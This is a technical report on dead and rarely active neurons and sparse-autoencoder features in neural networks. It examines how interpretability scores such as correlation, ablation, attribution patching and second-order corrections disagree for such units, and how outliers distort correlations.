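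In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted dead neurons in OPT, a family of language models with ReLU neurons and between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the feed-forward neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of text and code. Larger models had more dead neurons, and almost all of these were in the first half of the network. The layers with the most dead neurons also had the live neurons that fired most rarely.

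For 20 million independent tokens, the bound on the firing rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one firing in about 6.7 million tokens. A neuron with that rate would fire about 15,000 times in 100 billion tokens, so it could have learned something during training and yet look dead. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons may respond to patterns too rare for their data. This is plausible for at least some of the dead neurons, because the largest model had 5,351 neurons that each detect a small group of tokens, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. If a token never occurs in the probe set, a neuron that detects only that token will look dead.

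Whether a neuron looks dead can also depend on which positions in a text are sampled. Voita and colleagues noticed neurons that fire only at the first few positions. They also found that many neurons activated mostly on the marker that opens a text, so they excluded it when searching for token detectors. Discarding the beginnings of texts, perhaps to avoid massive activations, could make some of these neurons look dead.

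Some units stay silent even on a larger probe set. Simon and colleagues count an SAE feature as dead if it never fires on 100,000 held-out inputs, which puts an upper bound of 0.003 percent on its firing rate. The share of dead features levelled off at around that number of inputs, which suggests that most of them were not just slightly too rare to catch.

### How units die during training

The usual explanation for dead units is that a learning step changes a unit's incoming weights or bias so much that its pre-activation becomes negative on every training input. The gradient with respect to those weights is then zero, so the training error can no longer change them. The unit can recover if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. Penalties on large weights may still change its weights slightly, but they don't depend on whether the unit would be useful.

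In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) tracked inactive filters in ResNet-18, an image classifier with 3,904 convolutional filters. The number of inactive filters jumped early in training, and few recovered. A higher learning rate led to more dead filters, as did a stronger weight penalty, which keeps activations close to zero.

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also trained small networks on 10,000 handwritten digits to study the role of noise. Ordinary training estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, so each step contains noise. Training on this noise alone killed about as many neurons as ordinary training, while normally distributed noise killed far fewer. They suggest that this is because batch noise moves only the weights of live neurons, whereas normally distributed noise also moves the weights of dead ones and can bring them back.

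A unit that fires only rarely learns slowly. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) analysed a single ReLU unit with normally distributed inputs and a linear target. Near the solution, the remaining error in all but three directions of weight space shrinks at each step by a factor of about 1 − ηp, where η is the learning rate and p the firing rate. With η = 0.01, halving the error takes about 140 steps if p = 0.5 and about 69,000 if p = 0.001 (calculated for this report). Raising the learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because the directions in which the error shrinks faster limit the step size. Douglas and Yu conclude that the trouble with "dying" units is this slow learning, not the sparsity itself.

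SAEs can contain large numbers of near-dead features. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. About 60 percent of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and their firing rates formed a cluster separate from the rest. In the Anthropic SAE that the post tried to replicate, 4 percent of features were dead and 7 percent were in a similar ultra-low-frequency cluster. The author suspects the difference may come from the replication's simpler method of resetting rare features during training.

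The features in the cluster were also strangely alike. The incoming weight vectors of 97.5 percent of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average direction, and 95 percent of the features fired on one particular input. If a probe set contains this input and the features are silent on all the others, about 9,300 features fire exactly once, on the same input, and roughly 44 million pairs of them have a correlation of 1 (author's calculation). A search for groups of related features would then find a huge one, even though removing the whole cluster lowered the SAE's reconstruction score only from 92 to 91 percent.

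A reader of the post proposed that these features are still dying. A feature's weights change only when it fires, so a feature that rarely fires would take very long to stop firing completely, which agrees with Douglas and Yu's analysis. The post's author found the idea persuasive, but some of the evidence is against it. The reader expected the features to have unusually negative biases and did not find them in this SAE. The post also reports that the features began to fire more often late in training. The author's later run on a two-layer model produced truly dead features and few near-dead ones, so the proportion of each seems to depend on details of the setup.

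### Features that are dead from the start

Simon and colleagues found a cause of dead features that does not require any training. They trained SAEs with identical settings on the activations of several models. Almost no features were dead for GPT-2, but 72 percent were for AlphaFold3, a protein structure predictor. For every language model they tested, some settings produced an SAE without dead features, whereas for many protein and vision models even the best settings left most features dead. Within ESM3, a protein model, the share of dead features ranged from over 80 percent in early layers to under 20 percent in later ones.

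The explanation begins by splitting a feature's pre-activation in two. Let x be the vector of a layer's activations on one token, μ its mean over all tokens, and w_i the feature's incoming weights. With biases at zero, as they are at the start of training,

$$z_i=w_i\cdot\mu+w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first term is a shift that is the same for every token, and the second is a signal that varies with the token. Suppose the layer has an outlier dimension that stays near 1,000, as in the earlier example. A weight of +0.01 on that coordinate adds about 10 to the pre-activation, so the feature fires on every token, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so it never fires.

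Simon and colleagues measure the severity of such outlier dimensions by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖. Here σ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations, and the bars denote a vector's length. They derive the death rate from γ as follows. At the start of training, w_i is a random direction of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. The shift therefore varies from feature to feature roughly as a normal variable with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d, and the signal varies from token to token with standard deviation ‖σ‖/√d. Among N tokens, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, where C is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds once in N draws. For N = 100,000, C is about 4.26. A feature is dead if its shift is so negative that even this signal can't lift it above zero. The √d cancels, and

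$$P(\text{dead})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Many SAEs, including most of theirs, allow only a fixed number k of features to fire on each token. A feature can therefore be dead even if it has positive pre-activations, because it never ranks among the top k. For k = 64 and 8,192 features, the same reasoning gives Φ(2.42 − C/γ), which is a close approximation when γ exceeds 3. The table gives the values of both formulas (author's calculation).

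| Severity γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | – |
| 2 | 1.7% | – |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |
| Limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The middle column cannot exceed 50 percent because half of all random directions point along the mean and half against it. In the right-hand column, only the 64 features most closely aligned with the mean survive in the limit.

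In artificial data with a single outlier dimension, death rates always rose with γ. Simon and colleagues then computed γ for 454 combinations of model and layer from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings rather than values, was 0.82 between γ and the share of features that were never above zero, and 0.89 between γ and the share that failed to reach the top k. γ therefore puts layers in roughly the right order, but these correlations don't show that the predicted percentages are exact. In some layers of two protein models, 5 to 15 percent fewer features were dead than the formula predicts.

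The formula assumes that signals are normally distributed, but in those layers they had heavier tails. In one layer of ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3, enough to make some features fire that the formula predicted would be dead. These features count as alive, but they may fire on only a few extreme tokens out of 100,000. Any correlation computed for them would then depend entirely on those tokens.

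Before measuring γ, the researchers rescaled every token to a common size, because tokens with very large activations inflate σ more than μ and hide the outlier dimensions. Without this step, the rank correlation between γ and death across the layers of DINOv3-7B, a vision model, was −0.61, which would suggest that outliers prevent death.

The derivation applies to SAE features before training. An ordinary neuron's pre-activation also splits into a shift and a signal, but after training its weights no longer point in random directions, so the formula doesn't explain the dead neurons in OPT.

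### What mean-centring repairs

Dead features can revive during training, but how fast depends heavily on why they died. In artificial data with γ = 20, features that had failed to reach the top k revived within about 200,000 steps, as the dominant features shrank. Features that were never above zero revived only when the SAE's bias learned to cancel the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these features stayed dead. At γ of 30 or more, the bias had covered only 50 to 70 percent of the distance to the mean after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90 percent of all features were still dead.

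Mean-centring avoids the wait by starting the bias at the centre of the activations. This removes the shift, so every feature's pre-activation initially varies around zero. Centring cut the share of features that were dead at the start of training from 83 percent to near zero for ESM3 and from 98 percent to under 5 percent for AlphaFold3. The extra live features seem to be useful. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 features captured 73. Because an uncentred SAE can have too few live features, a search through it may miss a concept that the model represents.

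Many features can still be dead after centring if the activations vary in only a few directions. In Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of 4,096 directions account for 99 percent of the variance, and the features aligned with those directions fill the top k. Centring lowered the share of dead features at the start of training from 96 to 73 percent, and about 58 percent were dead after training. Whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, eliminated the remaining dead features at the start of training.

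Features that start well can still die during training. In a centred SAE for an image generator, a very strong penalty on activity killed about 80 percent of the features.

The method of computing the centre also affects how many features die. In four models, a few tokens with extreme activations pulled the ordinary mean far from the typical token. In one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, 55 percent of features were dead without centring, 89 percent with the ordinary mean and none with the geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all tokens, so a few distant tokens have little influence on it. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median by default.

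### Small activations instead of zeros

The count for OPT relies on exact zeros, which most current language models rarely produce. GELU, a common alternative to ReLU, multiplies the pre-activation by the probability that a standard normal variable is below it, so a pre-activation of −4 becomes −0.00013 instead of zero. A gated neuron's activation can be close to zero if either of its two factors is. Both kinds of neuron will therefore usually have a defined correlation, even if they do almost nothing.

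The pet unit shows why this is a problem. If we lower its original pre-activations by 8 and replace ReLU with GELU, the largest pre-activation is −4, on the first dog. The activation there is −0.00013, and those on the other pictures are at least 20,000 times closer to zero. The unit's activation has a correlation of −0.45 with "shows a pet", although ablating the unit changes the "pet" score by at most 0.00025 (author's calculation). Correlation ignores scale, so tiny values can produce as strong a correlation as large ones. The sign is also misleading, because the pre-activation still has a correlation of 0.75 with the label.

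Calling such a unit dead requires a threshold. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues count a neuron as inactive if the absolute value of its activation stays below 0.01 on every training input. By this rule, a GELU unit is inactive if all its pre-activations are below about −2.7 (author's calculation). With the same threshold, they found that inactive neurons also accumulated in networks with leaky ReLU and with Swish, another smooth nonlinearity. However, the number of units below a fixed threshold depends on the layer's scale. Multiplying a layer's activations by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but fewer units fall below 0.01.

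Dividing each unit's mean absolute activation by the average for its layer removes this dependence on scale, but it doesn't distinguish units that rarely fire from units that fire weakly. If the layer average is 0.5, a unit that fires on one input in 1,000 with an activation of 5 scores 0.01, and so does a unit with a constant activation of 0.005 (author's calculation). The first unit may be a precise detector, but the second carries no information about the input.

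Researchers in reinforcement learning use low activation as a sign that a neuron has stopped contributing. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced ReDo, which periodically checks every layer for "τ-dormant" neurons, where τ is the activation threshold. It gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. This greatly reduced the number of dormant neurons and improved the agents' performance. Switching to a different activation function reduced the number only mildly, so ReLU is not the sole cause.

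A neuron that ReDo has just reset is the opposite of the dead pet unit. It can fire and correlate highly with a label, but changing or ablating its activation doesn't affect the output until its outgoing weights grow.

*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) proposes GraMa, which has the same form as the dormancy score but uses the size of the training loss gradient instead of activations. The paper argues that a neuron's ability to learn depends on the gradients it receives. Agents performed markedly worse as the proportion of neurons with low learning capacity rose, and these neurons did not recover on their own.

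GraMa's score depends on which gradient one measures. Its formula uses the gradient with respect to the neuron's value h. If h is the activation after ReLU, a dead neuron with large outgoing weights can have a large gradient and be scored as healthy, even though its incoming weights receive no gradient. The dead pet unit, with its gradient of 2, is an example. A neuron that ReDo has just reset would have a gradient of zero and be scored as inactive, although it is about to start learning. Measuring the gradient with respect to the pre-activation or the incoming weights would identify the dead neuron correctly, but the newly reset one would still score zero until its outgoing weights had grown.

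## Why sensitivity and correlation rank rarely active neurons differently

Correlation and sensitivity measures can rank the same neurons in opposite orders because the firing rate affects each score differently. For the on-off unit in the firing-rate example, the output is y = βa + ε, where a is the unit's activation and ε is the background, with standard deviation s. When the unit fires, a equals h and the output rises by βh.

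### How each score scales with the firing rate

The table compares two such units with h = 1 and s = 1 (author's calculation). The common unit fires on half the inputs and raises the output by 0.2 when it fires. The rare unit fires on one input in 10,000 and raises the output by 5.

| Score | Formula | Common unit (p = 0.5, β = 0.2) | Rare unit (p = 0.0001, β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to activation | β | 0.2 | 5 |
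| Effect of ablation to zero, firing inputs only | βh | 0.2 | 5 |
| Correlation with the output | about (βh/s)√(p(1−p)) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gradient with respect to pre-activation, average | βp | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Effect of ablation to zero, average | βhp | 0.1 | 0.0005 |

The rare unit has 25 times the common unit's gradient, but half its correlation and 1/200 of its average ablation effect.

Most of this spread comes from how a score averages over inputs. Ablating the unit to zero changes the output by βh on a fraction p of inputs and by nothing on the others. If we raise the size of each effect to a power q, average over the n inputs and take the q-th root, we get (author's derivation)

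$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\Delta_i|^q\right)^{1/q}=\beta h\,p^{1/q}$$

With q = 1, this is the ordinary average, which is proportional to p. With q = 2, it is the root mean square, which is proportional to √p, like the correlation for a rare unit. As q grows, it approaches βh, the largest effect on any single input.

Ablating units to their mean activation gives the same ranking as correlation if no unit's activation is correlated with the rest of the network's contribution to the output. Ablation changes the output by β(a − ā), so the root mean square of the change is βσ_a. Under this condition, the correlation is βσ_a/σ_y, and the output's standard deviation σ_y is the same for every unit. Switching from correlation to ablation then changes the ranking only if the researcher also averages differently.

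Between the extremes, the rare unit can have a higher correlation than the common unit but a smaller average ablation effect. Suppose its effect stays at 5 while its firing rate p rises. Its correlation exceeds the common unit's once p passes 0.0004, but its average ablation effect doesn't until p passes 0.02. At p = 0.001, its correlation is 0.16 and the common unit's is 0.10, but its average ablation effect is 20 times smaller.

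Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) encountered this consequence of averaging in *AtP*, which defines a component's importance as its average effect over pairs of prompts. One of their tests used 120 pairs, built from six names, in which a language model has to work out who receives a drink. A few components responded only to a particular name. If a component affects the output on only one pair, its average effect is 1/120 of its effect on that pair. Kramár and colleagues leave open whether this is desirable, since that depends on the researcher's goal.

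Ablation has an advantage over correlation when a unit has fired only a few times. It compares the output with and without the unit on the same input, so the background ε cancels. If the rare unit fires once in 10,000 inputs, ablating it on that input gives an effect of exactly 5, whereas a regression on the recorded values estimates the effect with a standard error of about 1. However, the effect may differ on other inputs.

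If the unit never fires in the sample, it still has a gradient with respect to its activation, like the dead pet unit. This gradient estimates the effect of activating the unit, and Kramár and colleagues suggest using gradient-based scores this way to find SAE features that would have a large effect if activated. This is riskier in a real network than in the linear model, because the slope at zero may not hold for a full-sized activation on an input that doesn't normally produce one.

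### Disagreements that have nothing to do with rarity

Sensitivity and correlation can also rank neurons differently for reasons other than rare firing. For example, a unit with an outgoing weight of zero doesn't affect the output, but it can correlate with the output if it responds to the same thing as a unit that does. In the firing-rate example, one unit fires on half of the inputs and has a correlation of 0.71 with the output. If a unit with an outgoing weight of zero fires on 90 percent of those inputs and on 10 percent of the others, its correlation with the output is 0.57 (author's calculation).

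Conversely, a unit may raise the output by 1 whenever it fires, but fire only on inputs where the rest of the network lowers the output by 1 on average. Its correlation with the output is then zero, even though ablating it changes the output by 1 on those inputs.

Sensitivity and correlation scores also differ when a network contains copies of a unit. If four identical units together replace the unit with correlation 0.71, each has a quarter of its ablation effect but still has a correlation of 0.71. Such copies may be common in some networks. Lange and colleagues trained networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and found that it made groups of units behave like near-copies. The effect was weaker in a wider network. They suspect that a copy helps by supplying similar information to the next layer when its partner is off.

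A backup unit can completely hide the effect of ablating another unit. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 on cats and 0 elsewhere, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Each unit correlates perfectly with the output. Ablating either one changes nothing, because the other is enough to reach the cap. The gradient on cats is also zero for both units. Ablating both lowers the output on cats from 1 to 0.

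In other cases, the backup becomes active only after the main unit is removed. Removing the main unit directly changes the output, but the backup offsets that change, so the total effect is close to zero. Kramár and colleagues note that replacing a component's activation understates its direct effect when later components compensate. Ranking by direct effect avoids that problem but misses every unit that acts only through other units.

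### Where the slope is zero but the unit matters

The gradient can miss the effect of inputs on an inactive unit. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) when both inputs are 0. The pre-activation is −2, so both gradients are zero, but raising both inputs to 1.5 would increase the output to 1.

This makes the average gradient with respect to the pre-activation a poor guide for rarely active units. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its outgoing weight is 1. We raise every pre-activation by 1 and compare the actual change in the average output with the change that the average gradient predicts (author's calculation).

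| Firing rate p | Predicted by the gradient | Actual change | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00097 | 9.7 |

The gradient reflects only the inputs on which the unit already fires, which is half of them for the common unit. For the rare unit, most of the change comes from inputs that were just below the threshold, which the gradient omits because their slope was zero.

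Taking the gradient with respect to the activation avoids the unit's own threshold, but a later unit may have a threshold too. Suppose the output is max(y − 1, 0), where y is the activation of the unit under study. At y = 0.5 the gradient is zero, although raising y to 3 would produce an output of 2. At y = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 2. This is twice the effect of ablating the unit to zero, because the slope is zero between y = 0 and y = 1.

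Adding up the slopes along the path from y = 0 to y = 2 corrects the second error. The slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so the total is 1, the true effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues' conductance measure applies the same principle. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the inactive side of a ReLU as the standard example of a vanishing gradient and also recommends integrating along a path. It warns that gradient times input and a one-step path have the same weakness as the plain gradient.

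*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* points out that integrated gradients, the best-known method of this kind, can also give zero in flat regions. That zero has a clear meaning because, with enough steps, the scores add up to the difference in output between the two ends of the path. For the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), a path from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) stays below the threshold, so the output is zero at both ends and there is no difference to explain. To learn what an inactive unit can do, a researcher needs a path ending at an input that activates it. If the unit rarely fires, the researcher has to find such an input first.

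### Attribution patching and its false negatives

In activation patching, a form of ablation, a researcher runs a language model on two prompts, replaces one component's value on the first prompt with its value on the second, and records the change in output. Each component requires a separate run of the model. Kramár and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

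Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between the two values by the gradient on the first prompt:

$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

If a′ is zero, the estimate is gradient times activation with the sign reversed. Kramár and colleagues propose using the estimate as a filter and then patching the top-ranked components directly. Patching would reveal which of these were overestimated, but components with estimates that are far too low would never be patched, so false negatives are the greater danger.

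They found two common causes of false negatives, one of which is the flat region described above. Suppose a ReLU unit with an outgoing weight of 2 has a pre-activation of −2 on the first prompt and 3 on the second. Patching the second value into the first prompt raises the output by 6. If we apply the formula to the pre-activation, the estimate is zero because the gradient is zero at −2. In the reverse direction, from 3 to −2, the estimate is −10 and the true effect is −6. If we apply the formula to the activation instead, the estimate for the first patch is (3 − 0) × 2 = 6, which is correct (author's calculation).

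For this reason, Kramár and colleagues score neurons after the nonlinearity. This does not affect real patching, but it makes the output closer to linear in the value they change. For an inactive ReLU neuron, it removes the error at the neuron's own threshold.

Estimating effects from the slope can fail in attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. Queries and keys, the vectors that determine these attention weights, feed directly into a softmax function, which flattens out near 0 and 1. If changing one key moves its score relative to the other tokens from 6 to −6, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.03 (author's calculation). In Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, many of the worst false negatives were queries and keys with large changes in attention.

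The fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It greatly reduced false negatives among attention components, but it does not help with a neuron that acts through a later ReLU unit that is currently inactive, as in the example of max(y − 1, 0).

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10 percent, the estimate is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect (author's calculation). To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute estimates. Any path that avoids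 the dropped layer keeps its contribution.

GradDrop markedly improved the ranks of three neurons that attribution patching had ranked far too low. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that have a direct effect. These ratios fit well with the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

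GradDrop can also give a nonzero score to a unit with a backup. Suppose a 12-layer model contains a unit with a direct effect of 1, which a backup in a later layer fully offsets. The unit's total effect is 0, but the estimate is 1 when GradDrop removes the backup's layer. Averaging over the layers gives a score of about 0.09 (author's calculation), which may still be too low for the unit to stand out.

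Averaging over many prompt pairs protects rarely active neurons less than others. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so a bad estimate on one pair matters less in an average over many. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when a researcher has many prompt pairs. But if a neuron fires on only one pair, a false negative on that pair removes its whole score.

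To check for missed components, Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the components that attribution patching ranked low, and use the results to put an upper bound on the largest remaining effect. Over many prompts, this bound applies to the average effect. A unit with an effect of 5 on one prompt in 10,000 and no effect on the rest has an average effect of 0.0005, so it would satisfy a bound of 0.001.

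Most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so researchers can skip them when ablating to zero. Kramár and colleagues cite SAEs with 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of 500 neurons, which cuts the number of components to test by a factor of 20 to 50.

### Corrections since 2024

Later methods change the path, the backward pass or the order of the approximation. *EAP-GP* (2025) changes the path in attribution patching for edges, the connections between components. An earlier variant averages gradients along a straight line between two inputs, but that line can cross flat regions where the gradients are close to zero. EAP-GP uses the model's gradients to choose each step so that the path avoids those regions.

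RelP, another method from 2025, keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as leaving the forward pass unchanged but treating the attention weights and the scale of the normalization layers as constants in the backward pass. This prevents a saturated softmax from distorting the estimate. It also means that queries and keys must get a score of zero, since they affect the output only through the attention weights. Scoring those components therefore still requires the query-key repair of Kramár and colleagues.

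Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term. If δ is the change in a component's value and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output, their estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\cdot\delta+\frac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

Computing the extra term takes one more backward pass. The term reduced the error on the five components with the largest true effects in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia-410M on a task like the one with the drink, where the error rose from 22 to 47 percent because the change δ was too large for a single correction. Splitting δ into five steps reduced the error to 18 percent.

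Such a correction brought the estimate for one GPT-2 attention head, which detects repeated words, closer to its true effect. That effect is 0.765, which ranks the head 7th of 144. Attribution patching estimated 0.174, which ranked it 27th, and the corrected estimate of 0.404 ranked it 12th.

The method requires a smooth network, and Zhang and Wang did not test it on any model with ReLU neurons. Applying their formula to the pre-activation of an inactive ReLU unit doesn't help, because both the slope and the second derivative are zero there. A smooth nonlinearity may not solve the problem either. The table shows estimates for a unit whose pre-activation moves from −4 to 3 and whose output equals its activation (author's calculation).

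| Estimate of the change in output | GELU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.004 | 0 |
| With one second-order correction | −0.05 | 0 |
| With second-order corrections in five steps | 3.02 | 2.8 |
| True change | 3.00 | 3 |

A single correction makes the GELU estimate slightly worse because the curve at −4 contains almost no information about its shape above zero. Five steps work well for both because some of them start beyond the threshold, but they require ten backward passes instead of one.

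Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. A high value flags a component for correction. They define the score as infinite when the first-order estimate is zero, so an inactive ReLU unit would be flagged, but the single-step correction would not change its estimate. In Pythia-410M, the score flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large.

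For neurons, the nonlinearity at the patched component seems to cause more of the error in attribution patching than they conclude. They attribute most of the error to nonlinearities later in the network and say the one at the patched component matters little. But in their measurements on Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4 percent when they scored neurons before the nonlinearity and 6.2 percent when they scored them after it. Patching on either side of the nonlinearity has the same true effect, and the later layers are the same, so the neuron's own nonlinearity probably causes most of the difference.

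As part of their case, they report that a correction based only on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 percent. The printed correction is ½f″(z)δ², where f is the nonlinearity and z the pre-activation, but the chain rule requires multiplying this by ∂y/∂a, the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Without that factor, the correction has the wrong units, so its failure is weak evidence about whether local curvature matters.

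The small error after the nonlinearity supports Kramár and colleagues' advice to score neurons there. Second-order correction lowered the error only from 6.2 to 6.1 percent, and Zhang and Wang themselves recommend plain attribution patching for this case.

They also tested SAE features in two layers of GPT-2, using about 2,500 features per layer that had a measurable true effect on 50 prompts. Estimates from plain attribution patching already correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or higher, and the correction reduced the average error by 81 to 86 percent. These results are encouraging for sparse features, but the selection left out features with no effect on these prompts, and a correlation this high could mostly reflect a few features with large effects.

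*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses less compute by patching only a few components exactly and using the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the others. The paper gives three reasons to expect this to work: a few components account for most of the error, the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign, and each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task.

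The last assumption is doubtful for a unit that rarely fires. On prompts where the unit is inactive before and after patching, its true and estimated effects are both zero, so there is no error to learn from. A correction learned from such prompts would be close to zero even if the estimate is far off on the one prompt that activates the unit.

### What the experiments say about firing rate

Lange and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the two kinds of score disagree. They grouped units using upstream scores, such as covariance, and downstream scores, such as the gradient of the output, and the two sets of groupings hardly matched. For their preprint, they trained 270 small networks and kept 249, after discarding 21 with accuracy below 80 percent. They found much the same split in the journal version, which adds networks with 256 units per layer and networks with five hidden layers.

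Lange and colleagues also measured how well the grouping from one score fitted another score, because two groupings could differ a lot and still fit the same scores almost equally well. The results ruled this out as the explanation for the differences and confirmed the overall pattern of agreement within the two families and disagreement between them.

The study did not isolate the effect of firing rate. It treats inactive units differently only in the grouping algorithm, which puts any unit with zero similarity to every other unit in a separate "unused" group. If a unit is dead on the test images, its covariance and the sensitivity of its activation to the pixels are both zero, so both upstream scores would place it in the unused group.

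The downstream scores would probably not put dead units in a group of their own. In the last hidden layer, the class scores are a weighted sum of the activations, so their gradient with respect to a unit's activation is that unit's outgoing weights. If Lange and colleagues measured activations after ReLU, as their formulas suggest, a dead unit with ordinary outgoing weights would join one of the ordinary groups. Dead units alone could therefore create some agreement within each family and some disagreement between them. The size of this effect depends on how many units were dead, which neither version reports.

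Rare firing has a similar but weaker effect. Covariance shrinks as units fire more rarely, and the upstream score based on pixel sensitivity includes only inputs on which both units are active. The downstream gradient in the last hidden layer, however, doesn't depend on firing.

Lange and colleagues found that normalizing the scores usually made little difference to the groups. Normalizing removes differences in overall scale, including those that come from firing rates, so this result suggests that rarity is not the main explanation. It isn't conclusive, because even a normalized covariance has a low maximum when one unit fires much more often than the other.

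Class selectivity can overrate rarely active units, the opposite of correlation's error. Leavitt and Morcos describe a unit that fires on only ten pictures, all of cats, and so has the highest possible selectivity index. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, ablating it could change at most ten predictions, or 0.1 percentage points of accuracy (author's calculation). The unit would rank first by selectivity but near the bottom by average ablation effect.

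Accuracy collapsed when they strongly rewarded selectivity, which is consistent with the view that selectivity is a poor measure of importance. But this comparison is between whole networks, so it doesn't show whether the most selective units within a network are also the least important.

A more direct test would measure each unit's firing rate, correlation and average ablation effect in the same trained network. Under the linear model, the average ablation effect of a rare on-off unit divided by its absolute correlation should equal σ_y√p, where σ_y is the output's standard deviation and p is the unit's firing rate. This ratio should rise with a slope of ½ when plotted against the firing rate on logarithmic axes. The gradient divided by the correlation should fall with a slope of −½ if rare units don't fire more strongly or more weakly than common ones (author's derivation).

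If the points follow these lines, firing rate explains most of the disagreement. If they scatter widely at every firing rate, shared causes, copies and backup units are more likely explanations. The test should include only units that have fired often enough, perhaps a hundred times, because with fewer firings, noise in the correlation would also scatter the points.

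## How outliers change correlation and ablation scores

A single extreme input can create a correlation between two unrelated units or hide a real one. Ablation doesn't fully avoid the problem, because extreme values can also make a unit look far more important than it is.

### One extreme input

Suppose that two units have activations with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation on all but one of n inputs. On the last input, both activations equal k. The Pearson formula then gives (author's derivation)

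$$r=\frac{k^2}{n+k^2}$$

With n = 10,000 and k = 100, r is 0.5, and all of it comes from one input. If the units have a correlation of ρ on the ordinary inputs, and their extreme values k₁ and k₂ differ, the formula becomes

$$r=\frac{\rho+k_1k_2/n}{\sqrt{(1+k_1^2/n)(1+k_2^2/n)}}$$

The table shows some results for n = 10,000 (author's calculation).

| Correlation on ordinary inputs | First unit's extreme value | Second unit's extreme value | Measured correlation |
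|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 100 | −100 | −0.10 |

In the fourth row, only one unit has an extreme value. This outlier adds nothing to the covariance but increases that unit's standard deviation by 41 percent, so the correlation drops from 0.8 to 0.57. In the last row, the outlier reverses the sign of the correlation.

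A larger probe set reduces the effect of a single outlier. With a million inputs, the correlation of 0.50 in the second row falls to 0.01. But if a fixed fraction q of inputs is extreme, q replaces 1/n, and r = qk²/(1 + qk²) for a probe set of any size.

### Why trimming can delete a rare feature

The same formula describes two units that detect the same rare concept. Suppose both have background activity with standard deviation 1 and reach 100 on Welsh text, which makes up one input in 10,000. Their correlation is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the units were unrelated except that one corrupted file drove both to 100. The coefficient depends only on the values, so it can't distinguish a rare, strong and meaningful activation from an error.

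A fresh sample can help tell these outliers apart. The corrupted file will probably not appear in it, but Welsh text will recur at about the same rate if the sample is large enough. Massive activations will recur too, but they depend on a token's position or on common tokens such as full stops, and hardly at all on the text's topic.

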